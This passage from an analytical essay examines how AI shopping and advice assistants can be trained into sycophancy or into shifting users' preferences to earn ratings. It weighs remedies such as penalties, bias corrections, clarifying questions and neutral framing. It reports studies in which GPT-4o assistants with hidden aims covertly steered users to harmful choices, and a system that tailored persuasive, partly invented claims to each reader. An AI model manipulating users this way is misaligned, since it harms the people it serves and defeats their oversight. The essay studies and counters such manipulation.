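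A short horizon doesn't prevent influence that works immediately, as the one- and two-turn conversations of Williams and colleagues show. It can even favour influence that does damage later. Suppose the shopper would normally rate the assistant 0.6 each week. Exaggerated praise raises her first rating to 0.8, but she then trusts the assistant less and gives 0.3 each week after that. The praise increases the total rating over one week, from 0.6 to 0.8, but reduces it over two, from 1.2 to 1.1. Carroll and colleagues describe the same pattern in clickbait, which YouTube hoped to reduce by training its recommender system with a longer horizon.

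Discounting later ratings is a compromise, but in the peanut example the discount has to be steep. If each week counts for a fixed fraction of the week before, and the weeks continue indefinitely, shifting her tastes gives a higher discounted total whenever that fraction is above 3/7, or about 0.43.

Short horizons also make an assistant less useful, because it can't learn to accept a low rating today to teach the user something she will value next month. And the effective horizon may be longer than the one used in training. A developer who trains on single conversations but keeps whichever version gets the best ratings over three months is still selecting for influence on users that raises ratings within those three months.

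### Penalising changes of taste, or giving no credit for them

A designer can instead penalise the assistant for changing the user's preferences, as Max Harms proposes. How large the penalty must be depends on how far ahead the assistant plans. A single penalty of 1 point outweighs the 0.9 that the assistant gains by shifting the shopper's tastes over four weeks, but not the 1.3 it gains over five. The constrained real-time objective avoids this calculation by forbidding such shifts, but in most of the examples Carroll and colleagues consider, it permits only inaction.

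The designer also needs to estimate how the user's preferences would have developed without the assistant, which nobody observes. If the designer attributes a change to the assistant that would have happened anyway, the assistant has a reason to resist that change. If the designer misses a change that the assistant caused, the assistant is not penalized for it. A penalty also discourages wanted influence, such as a tutor getting a pupil interested in mathematics.

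Another method gives the assistant no credit for changing the user's tastes, but no penalty either. The assistant can affect her ratings through what it buys and by changing what she likes. The designer counts only the first effect, by scoring each week with the preferences she would have had without the assistant. If her tastes would have stayed the same, promoting flashy packs scores 0.4 over two weeks and serving her scores 1.2. Promotion also scores lower over any longer period, so the designer doesn't have to choose the size of a penalty.

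This objective removes the reward for influence but gives the assistant no reason to avoid it, so the assistant may still change the user as a side effect of pursuing something else. If Derek would have kept his ambition without any assistant, an assistant with this objective would also push him into becoming a poet and ignore his later unhappiness. The objective needs the same unobserved baseline as the penalty. It would also give a tutor no credit for creating an enjoyment of mathematics.

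### Training without user ratings

A developer can also stop using user ratings as a reward. This removes the most direct incentive to please each user, but the developer loses free data from real use. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. A developer can still use much of this information by having people investigate low ratings and write tests for the faults they find. This is slower and costs more, and it will miss flattery, which users rarely mark down.

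Paid raters can also be influenced, but Williams and colleagues point out that the model usually knows nothing about the individual rater, so it can't target personal weaknesses. (Raters may also have aims of their own; see "Allowing for people who shape their signals".) Replacing people with an AI judge brings a different risk, because the judge's scoring rules can reward agreeing with the user. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had Claude Opus write scoring rules for 20 desirable qualities, including supportiveness and social harmony. The rules for social harmony rewarded avoiding "contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". A small Llama model trained on rules that emphasised these qualities agreed inappropriately 39.9 percent of the time, compared with 36.9 percent under rules that prioritised their opposites. The researchers had picked the qualities because they seemed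 likely to reward agreement; randomly chosen qualities raised the rate in some cases and lowered it in others.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also checked how much raters favour agreement in three public datasets. Overall, raters preferred the more agreeable answer only slightly more often than the less agreeable one, by margins of 1.5 to 10.6 percentage points. Much of this came from cases where the user was right. But when users made invalid claims about moral or personal matters, the margin was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where users of a public website vote on answers, and −2.3 points in Community Alignment, for which researchers recruited people in five countries to represent diverse values. User ratings therefore seem riskier than carefully collected ones when people most need someone to disagree with them.

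Even so, dropping ratings is unlikely to eliminate sycophancy, because much of it arises earlier in training. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) used three sycophancy benchmarks to test three open models after each stage of training. Once the models had learned to imitate example answers, but before any preference training, their scores were already at least 92 percent of their scores after preference training. Preference training raised the score by an average of 4.2 points in four of the nine comparisons, lowered it in four and left it unchanged in one. These models learned from fixed public datasets, so the results don't cover training on live user ratings of the kind OpenAI added.

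Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, found that different sycophantic behaviours arise at different stages of training. They tested 13 versions of open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already leaned towards an answer suggested in the question, more so when the suggestion came from a professor than from an unreliable person. When a user merely objected to an answer the model had given, those models mostly kept it, while every version with further training gave in more often. But Yang and colleagues found that models at the same early stage abandoned 59 to 78 percent of their correct answers under pressure. The simulated users in Yang's study gave reasons and citations, which may explain part of the difference.

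Some of this early sycophancy could come from ratings. OpenAI says existing models wrote some of the example answers it uses for training. If user ratings shaped those models, their habits can pass to a new model even if it never trains on ratings.

### Correcting a reward for agreement

Developers who keep using ratings can try to remove the bias from the reward. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out when training increases agreement with a user's false belief. In their idealised model, training multiplies the probability of each answer by exp(k × reward), where k is the strength of training, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Agreement becomes more common exactly when this factor is larger, on average, for answers that agree with the user than for answers that correct them.

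A small bias in the ratings can have a large effect on behaviour. Suppose a model agrees with a false belief 30 percent of the time, and agreeing earns 0.5 more reward than correcting it. With k at 2, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e, or about 2.72, which raises the rate to 54 percent. With k at 4, the rate rises to 76 percent.

Checking that corrections get a higher average reward isn't enough, because strong training gives most weight to the highest-scoring answers. Suppose one agreeing answer in ten is charming enough to score 2, the other nine score 0, and every correction scores 0.5. With k at 0.5, agreement falls from 30 to 28 percent. With k at 2, it rises to 50 percent, although corrections still have the higher average reward. Shapira and colleagues find a similar effect when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest reward.

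They propose subtracting just enough reward from agreeing answers to keep agreement from becoming more common than it was before this training. Of all the policies that meet this condition, the resulting policy is the closest to the one ordinary training would have produced. In the example with a constant advantage of 0.5, the penalty is 0.5 and the rate of agreement stays at 30 percent.

The penalty works only if there is a reliable way to recognise both agreement and false beliefs. If it applied to every user, the assistant would contradict people who were right. It also leaves in place whatever sycophancy the model already had, which Yang and colleagues found to be most of its sycophancy. The penalty is harder to apply to wishes than to facts, because if a user says she now loves flashy packs, the assistant can't look up whether she is wrong.

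### Comparing ratings with earlier preferences

An evaluator can look for an influence incentive by having simulated users rate the assistant with their current preferences, then scoring the same conversations by the preferences those users started with. If training shifts the peanut shopper's tastes over ten weeks, her average rating rises from 0.60 to 0.93, while the score by her original preferences falls from 0.60 to 0.12. When the two scores diverge, the assistant may be earning its reward by changing people. The unsalted peanuts example would produce the same pattern, so a person still has to judge whether the change was legitimate, using the tests in "Telling advice from manipulation".

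With real users, the evaluator can record what a sample of people want before they start, then randomly assign some of them to a version that was never trained on ratings. If preferences change more in one group, the difference between the versions is the likely cause. This takes months and needs many participants, because people's answers also vary for other reasons.

An evaluator can test whether an assistant targets a minority of users by sending it pairs of requests that differ only in the user's background. The requests should resemble those used in training, since Williams and colleagues found that general benchmarks missed what their models had learned. The evaluator should also score conversations with vulnerable users separately. If these users make up 2 percent of all users, a random sample of 1,000 conversations will include about 20 of theirs, and harm in all 20 would hardly change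 the average.

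## Asking questions and presenting options without steering

An assistant with no incentive to change its user can still steer her by accident through the questions it asks and how it presents her options. Staying silent doesn't avoid the problem, because the assistant then has to guess what she wants. The designer has to decide when a question is worth the interruption and how to ask it.

### When a question is worth its cost

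Suppose a right guess is worth 1 to the user and a wrong one 0. If the assistant acts on its best guess, which has probability p of being right, the expected value is p. If it asks first and the answer settles the matter, the value is 1 minus the burden of asking. Asking is therefore better when that burden is less than 1 − p, the chance of being wrong. For the peanut shopper, the burden must be less than 0.12 when the posterior is 0.88, and less than 0.50 when the posterior is 0.50.

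This is a special case of a rule from decision theory, which Pranav M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, apply to AI assistants:

value of a question = (expected value of the best action after the answer) − (expected value of the best action now)

By this rule, a question is worthless if no answer would change what the assistant does. Suppose the shopper's answers, like her purchases, match her wish 88 percent of the time. If the assistant's posterior is already 0.88, an unexpected answer only lowers it to 0.50, which gives the assistant no reason to switch packs, so asking gains nothing. The same question is worth 0.38 when the posterior is 0.50.

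The threshold also depends on how much a mistake would cost. If the wrong pack would cost the shopper 60p, a 12 percent chance of error justifies taking about 7p worth of her time with a question. For a non-refundable £600 flight, the same chance of error justifies taking £72 worth. A question about a lasting taste can be worth more than one about a single purchase, because the answer may be useful for months.

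An assistant that is overconfident about the choice set will ask too little. Suppose a question costs 0.20 and the shopper never noticed the plain pack. An assistant that assumes she saw both packs has a posterior of 0.88 that she prefers the flashy one, so it buys that pack without asking. It is right half the time and earns 0.50 on average, compared with 0.80 if it had asked. If the shop lists the plain pack ten times, the assistant's posterior rises to 0.97, and it will ask only if the cost is below 0.03. The mistake is hard to discover because the question would have given her a chance to say that she didn't know about the plain pack. An assistant that allows an even chance that she never noticed it has a posterior of 0.63 after one purchase and will ask at any cost below 0.37.

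These figures assume that the question doesn't influence the answer. Suppose the assistant asks, "You'd like the flashy pack again, wouldn't you?", and 40 percent of shoppers would say yes whatever they wanted, while the rest would answer truthfully. A yes then raises the probability that the shopper wants the flashy pack from 0.50 to only 0.71, and the value of the question falls from 0.50 to 0.30. A developer who scores the assistant by whether its purchases match users' answers won't see the loss, because everyone who said yes gets what she agreed to. And if the shopper had no preference until the assistant asked, the leading question may have created the preference her answer expresses.

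### Training an assistant to ask better questions

Pranav M R and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, as an assistant that asks users about the pictures they want made. They started with detailed descriptions of photographs, hid between 1 and 15 details from each, and had a language model rewrite the rest as an ordinary request. A simulated user had the full description but answered only what the assistant asked. The assistant then wrote its own description of the picture, and its reward was the share of hidden details it had recovered.

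The training improved the model's questions but not its guesses. When the models could ask one question per hidden detail, the untrained model recovered 28 percent of the details and the trained one 78 percent. When they couldn't ask any questions, the untrained model recovered 15 percent and the trained one 14 percent.

The training did not teach the models when to stop asking questions. In another test, the assistant could ask up to two questions per hidden detail and decided when to stop. The trained models asked fewer questions than there were details to find, and recovered 7 to 13 percentage points less than when the researchers fixed the number of questions. This result isn't surprising, because during training the models had never chosen when to stop and were not penalized for asking questions.

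In a preregistered study, 76 people then used the trained and untrained models for three pictures each. They looked at a photograph, wrote a request for a copy of it, and answered up to 15 questions, stopping whenever they liked.

| Average per picture | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Words in questions and answers | 195 | 267 |
| Time taken | 534 seconds | 440 seconds |
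| Gain in the description's similarity to the original | 0.018 | 0.035 |
| Gain in the picture's similarity to the original | 0.009 | 0.016 |

Both gains are small on a scale where 1 means identical, but training roughly doubled them. People answered fewer questions and finished sooner, though they read and wrote 37 percent more words. The trained model asked fewer yes-or-no questions and got longer replies. Counting questions alone would exaggerate how much effort it saved, and nobody measured how tiring people found it.

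The participants could look at the photograph the whole time, so every question had a right answer. But someone who wants "a nice picture of a family at breakfast" may not have decided what the table is made of. Pranav M R and colleagues point out that the table matters more than the food if the picture is for a furniture catalogue, but their training reward counted every hidden detail equally. Their results are good evidence that a model can learn to draw out what a user has already decided they want, but much weaker evidence about users who are still making up their minds.

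### Answering several readings at once

An assistant can also answer each plausible reading of a request and let the user pick. If someone asks a film database for horror films and thrillers with a budget of 20 million, the budget may apply to both kinds of film or only to the thrillers. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to state each reading next to its answer. They rewarded it for the share of valid answers it covered when a request was ambiguous, and for the share of its answers that were correct when the request was clear. The training data needed only the valid answers, which a developer can collect wherever annotators disagree.

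On ambiguous database requests, the trained model gave every valid answer 74 percent of the time. With only instructions to look for ambiguity, the same model did so 4 percent of the time, and after ordinary training on examples, 59 percent. On ambiguous questions about a passage of text, the trained model covered every answer 61 percent of the time, compared with 46 percent with instructions alone.

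The drawback is that the trained model often gives extra answers to clear requests. When a question about a passage had only one correct answer, the model typically gave about two answers. It included the correct one 91 percent of the time, but only 41 percent of all the answers it gave were correct. On clear database requests, where a program could check each answer during training, 75 percent of its answers were correct.

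Saparina and Lapata say that their method saves a round of conversation, but they didn't measure how much effort it takes to read the result. Their human judges checked only whether each interpretation fitted its answer, which it did about nine times in ten. Suppose replying to a question takes a user four times as much effort as reading one extra answer. Showing two interpretations, which adds one answer, then takes a quarter of the effort of a question, and showing five takes the same effort. They set a limit of five and suggest that a clarifying question may be better beyond that.

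The method suits answers that a user can ignore without consequence, such as search results, but not actions like booking a flight. The list of interpretations is also a choice set, so the assistant should store it with the user's pick.

### Setting the order, the wording and the default

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that nudges are inevitable because every choice is framed in some way. The philosopher Philipp Koralus disagrees in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025). He argues that many choices stay the same when the options are reworded in equivalent ways, and that some framing effects shrink as people gain experience. He also cites an analysis that found no remaining evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias, the tendency of journals to print positive results. Finally, he distinguishes frames that nobody designed from frames designed to push people.

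That last point helps less with an assistant, because somebody has to write the rule that decides which option comes first. But the designer can choose a rule that doesn't depend on which option anyone wants the user to pick.

*Random order* is the simplest such rule. Suppose 30 percent of shoppers take whichever pack comes first, the rest take the one they want, and 80 percent of all shoppers want value. If the flashy pack always comes first, 24 percent of shoppers get the wrong pack. Random order reduces that to 15 percent, and always putting the plain pack first reduces it to 6 percent. But with the plain pack first, every error falls on a shopper with the less common taste, and her choice then looks like evidence that she wanted value. Random order gives both groups the same error rate and lets the designer measure the effect of position. However, it doesn't weaken that effect for any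 individual, and a list that changes order every week is annoying to use.

*Several frames* can offset one another, as when a label gives both the lean and the fat content of mince. But using several takes more space, and one still has to come first. Koralus points out that the order may matter on a pension form that asks people both whether they accept a plan and whether they reject it.

*Showing reasons* lets the user see what a recommendation depends on. If the assistant says it listed a hotel first because the hotel is near the station, a user who is driving can disregard that reason. But reasons also persuade, and an assistant can slant them without saying anything false. One safeguard is to judge every option by the same criteria and include the main drawback of each, though this gives the user more to read.

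*Preselecting nothing* gives the assistant better evidence of what a user wants, because accepting a default reveals little. But it takes more of the user's attention. Koralus notes that a form people must complete before they can continue is itself slightly coercive, and nobody has time to choose everything from scratch. Preselecting nothing makes most sense for choices that are rare or hard to undo.

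*A default that the user has set* saves that attention without handing the decision to someone else. Koralus gives a supporting example, although he is making a different point. A person who has stocked her fridge with care can eat whatever she finds there and expect to approve of the choice on reflection. But defaults become outdated. Koralus describes how employees with guaranteed pensions had little reason to plan for retirement, and how not planning hurt people once those pensions became rare. A user's default should therefore have a date or condition for review. A new user hasn't set any defaults, so the designer's rule still matters at the start.

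### What assistants with hidden aims did

A fair layout won't protect a user if the assistant is working against her. Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, tested this in a randomised experiment with 233 people. Some participants chose a product to buy, such as a fitness tracker, and others decided how to handle an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Each person worked through three invented situations, each with one good option and three harmful ones in random order. They rated the options, talked with an assistant for at least ten turns, and then rated the options again.

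The assistants all ran on GPT-4o and had the participant's personality scores. One was instructed to help. Another had a hidden aim and earned 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option, 50 for either of the other two and none for the good one. A third had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics.

| Share of decisions | Helpful assistant | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
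|---|---|---|---|
| Purchases: moved to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Purchases: moved to the good option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional problems: moved to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional problems: moved to the good option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

The purchase figures here come from the paper's detailed results and differ slightly from those in its abstract. Cohen's h is a standard measure of the gap between two percentages, and by convention 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. For moves to a harmful option, h was between 0.64 and 0.68 when comparing the helpful assistant with the other two.

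The list of tactics made almost no difference. Sabour and colleagues go a little too far in concluding that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, because the second assistant was also instructed to influence people covertly and to consider the weaknesses that went with their personality. The experiment therefore doesn't show what an assistant would do if it merely earned a commission.

Other features of the design make the size of the effect uncertain. No group decided without an assistant, so part of each gap may come from the helpful assistant improving people's choices. The "harmful" rows also include people who switched from one harmful option to another. Participants were playing a role with no money at stake, so they may have given in more easily than they would in a real shop.

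People rarely noticed the manipulation. Among those making purchases, 87 percent of people with the second assistant called it helpful, and only 13 percent mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. For the third assistant, the figures were 79 and 29 percent. Nobody had asked them directly about an ulterior motive, however. A developer who relied on users' reports of helpfulness would have missed most of the manipulation. Comparing users' ratings of the options before and after the conversation revealed it.

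### Searching for persuasive frames automatically

The assistants in that experiment improvised, but *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that searches for persuasive wording step by step. A language model writes a text, estimates what a particular reader would believe after reading it, and scores how well the text fits the facts. A program then calculates how much the seller would gain from those beliefs, and the model uses the result to write a better version.

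In the main example, an estate agent called Jeremy introduces himself to two buyers. Henry likes hiking and wants a low-maintenance house. Lilly has three children and a dog. The system told Henry that Jeremy hikes and that his past as a building contractor helps him find low-maintenance homes. It told Lilly that he owns a dog and that the same experience helps him find spacious homes. By the model's estimates, Jeremy's payoff rose from 0.30 with his ordinary profile to 0.40 with Henry, and from 0.33 to 0.42 with Lilly. If he could have made them believe anything, the most he could have got was 0.41 with Henry and 0.46 with Lilly.

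The fact check was lenient. The text for Henry says that Jeremy specialises in homes for outdoor enthusiasts, and the text for Lilly says he has spent eight years helping families find homes in the suburbs. Neither claim appears in the profile the system started from.

The researchers then asked 50 Americans what each buyer would expect of the houses Jeremy showed them. The tailored texts shifted their answers in the direction the model predicted, but by less than it predicted. The participants were guessing what a fictional buyer would believe, and nobody bought a house. Dütting and colleagues also prove that finding the best wording can be computationally intractable when the seller's recommendations are fixed. However, this is a worst-case result, and a seller only needs to improve on the current wording.

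A company that tests several wordings and keeps whichever sells most is running a slow version of this search. A designer could run the same search but score each text by how accurate it leaves the reader's beliefs instead of by what the seller gains. Nobody seems to have tested this. The results would still need checking with real people, since the model overestimated how much the texts would sway them.

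### Questions instead of nudges

Koralus thinks assistants should mostly help people inquire. He argues that people now face more decisions than anyone can handle alone, but that those who let software frame their decisions gradually stop governing themselves. He calls the result "autocomplete for life". Nudges tailored to each person make this worse, because the public can't debate a nudge when everyone sees a different one. A nudge also depends on somebody's current model of what is good for people, and people who follow the nudge get less practice at noticing when that model is out of date.

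He argues that a question can change someone's mind while leaving the new view her own. Suppose she thinks that knowledge is justified true belief. A philosopher asks whether she knows that it is noon if it is noon and her watch shows noon, but only because it stopped at that time. She will probably decide that she doesn't, and revise her view. The revision rests on her own judgment, no matter who asked the question.

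Koralus takes as his model a good philosophy tutor, who makes sure that a student has faced the main questions on a topic without trying to win her over. The aim is what he calls *erotetic equilibrium*, where no relevant question would change her judgment. A banner announcing today's most popular dish fails this standard because it may lead a hurried customer to order out of fear of missing out, which she wouldn't accept as a reason if she stopped to think.

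A tutor's question helps a user work out what she thinks, whereas the clarifying questions at the start of this section give the assistant information that the user already has. A tutor's question can therefore be worth asking even when the assistant would learn nothing from the answer. This makes Koralus's proposal most useful when the user has no settled wish, which is where the value-of-information rule is weakest.

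But questions also frame choices. "Have you compared the weights?" leads a shopper towards the plain peanuts, and "Will your guests see the packet?" leads her towards the flashy ones. Sabour and colleagues gave their third assistant tactics that included diversion, and their example of it includes a question: "Let's not focus on the price right now. Have you fully grasped its features?" The assistant used diversion in 23 percent of its messages about purchases.

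Koralus concedes that a manipulator can use questions. He replies that the assistant must itself seek the truth and draw its questions from what communities of inquirers have found important. Whoever compiles those questions could still use them to manipulate users. He wants users to control the list and choose among competing ones, which would help, but most people will probably keep the default. His argument is philosophical, and he reports no experiment to support it.

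His standard suggests a test in which the evaluator asks some users a question that favours one option and others a question that favours its rival, then asks both groups to choose. If their choices differ, the evaluator asks each group the other question and lets them choose again. If the groups now agree, the first question had merely come too early. If they still differ, the order of the questions is steering people.

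Many users just want an answer. In the picture study, people typically answered only about three of the 15 available questions, even though they could earn a bonus for a good result. Koralus accepts that nobody can consider every question, and says a direct answer is enough where the user would very likely stand by it on reflection. An assistant can therefore answer first, then add the one consideration most likely to change the user's mind. This keeps some of the benefit of a tutor's question without making the user work through a series of them.

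### One request from start to finish

The peanut shopper writes, "Six packs of peanuts for Saturday, please, the ones on offer." The assistant checks her assumption that one of the packs is on offer. Last week's offer on the flashy pack has ended, and neither pack is on offer now. She may want the flashy pack and have mentioned the offer only to identify it, or she may want whatever is cheap.

Her record shows three flashy purchases, and nothing suggests she ever noticed the plain pack. If the assistant assumed she had seen both packs, those purchases would put the probability that she likes flashy packs above 0.99, and it wouldn't ask. If it allows an even chance that she never noticed the plain one, the probability is 0.63. A question is then worth up to 0.37, and the burden of interrupting her is perhaps 0.10, so the assistant asks.

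It tells her that the offer on the peanuts has ended and describes both packs, one at £2.00 for 250 grams and the other at £2.60 for 200 grams. It uses the brand names, because calling the packs "plain" and "flashy" would frame the choice. It lists them in random order, preselects neither, and asks which she would like or whether she doesn't mind. Because it needs a default, it also says that it will buy three of each if she hasn't replied by noon on Friday. It doesn't write, "The offer on your favourite peanuts has ended. Shall I get them anyway?", because that would presume she has a favourite, mention only one pack, and make yes the easy reply.

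She replies that she never noticed the cheaper one and asks if it is as good. The assistant says that both contain only peanuts, oil and salt, and that it has no reliable information about the taste. "Just tell me which to get," she writes. Another question would now bother her more than it would help. The assistant recommends the cheaper pack because she asked for the ones on offer and the ingredients are the same. It adds that the other might look better on the table, if that matters to her.

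She takes the cheaper pack. The assistant stores her messages, the two packs with their prices and order, and its recommendation of the pack she chose. It doesn't store "prefers plain peanuts", because she was following advice and buying for guests.

The following week, the assistant asks which pack she would like from now on. This question is more useful than the first because the answer will apply to every later shop. She says the cheaper one, unless its price goes above £2.50. The assistant saves this as her default, in her own words and with the date. When the price reaches £2.60 the next spring, it asks her again.
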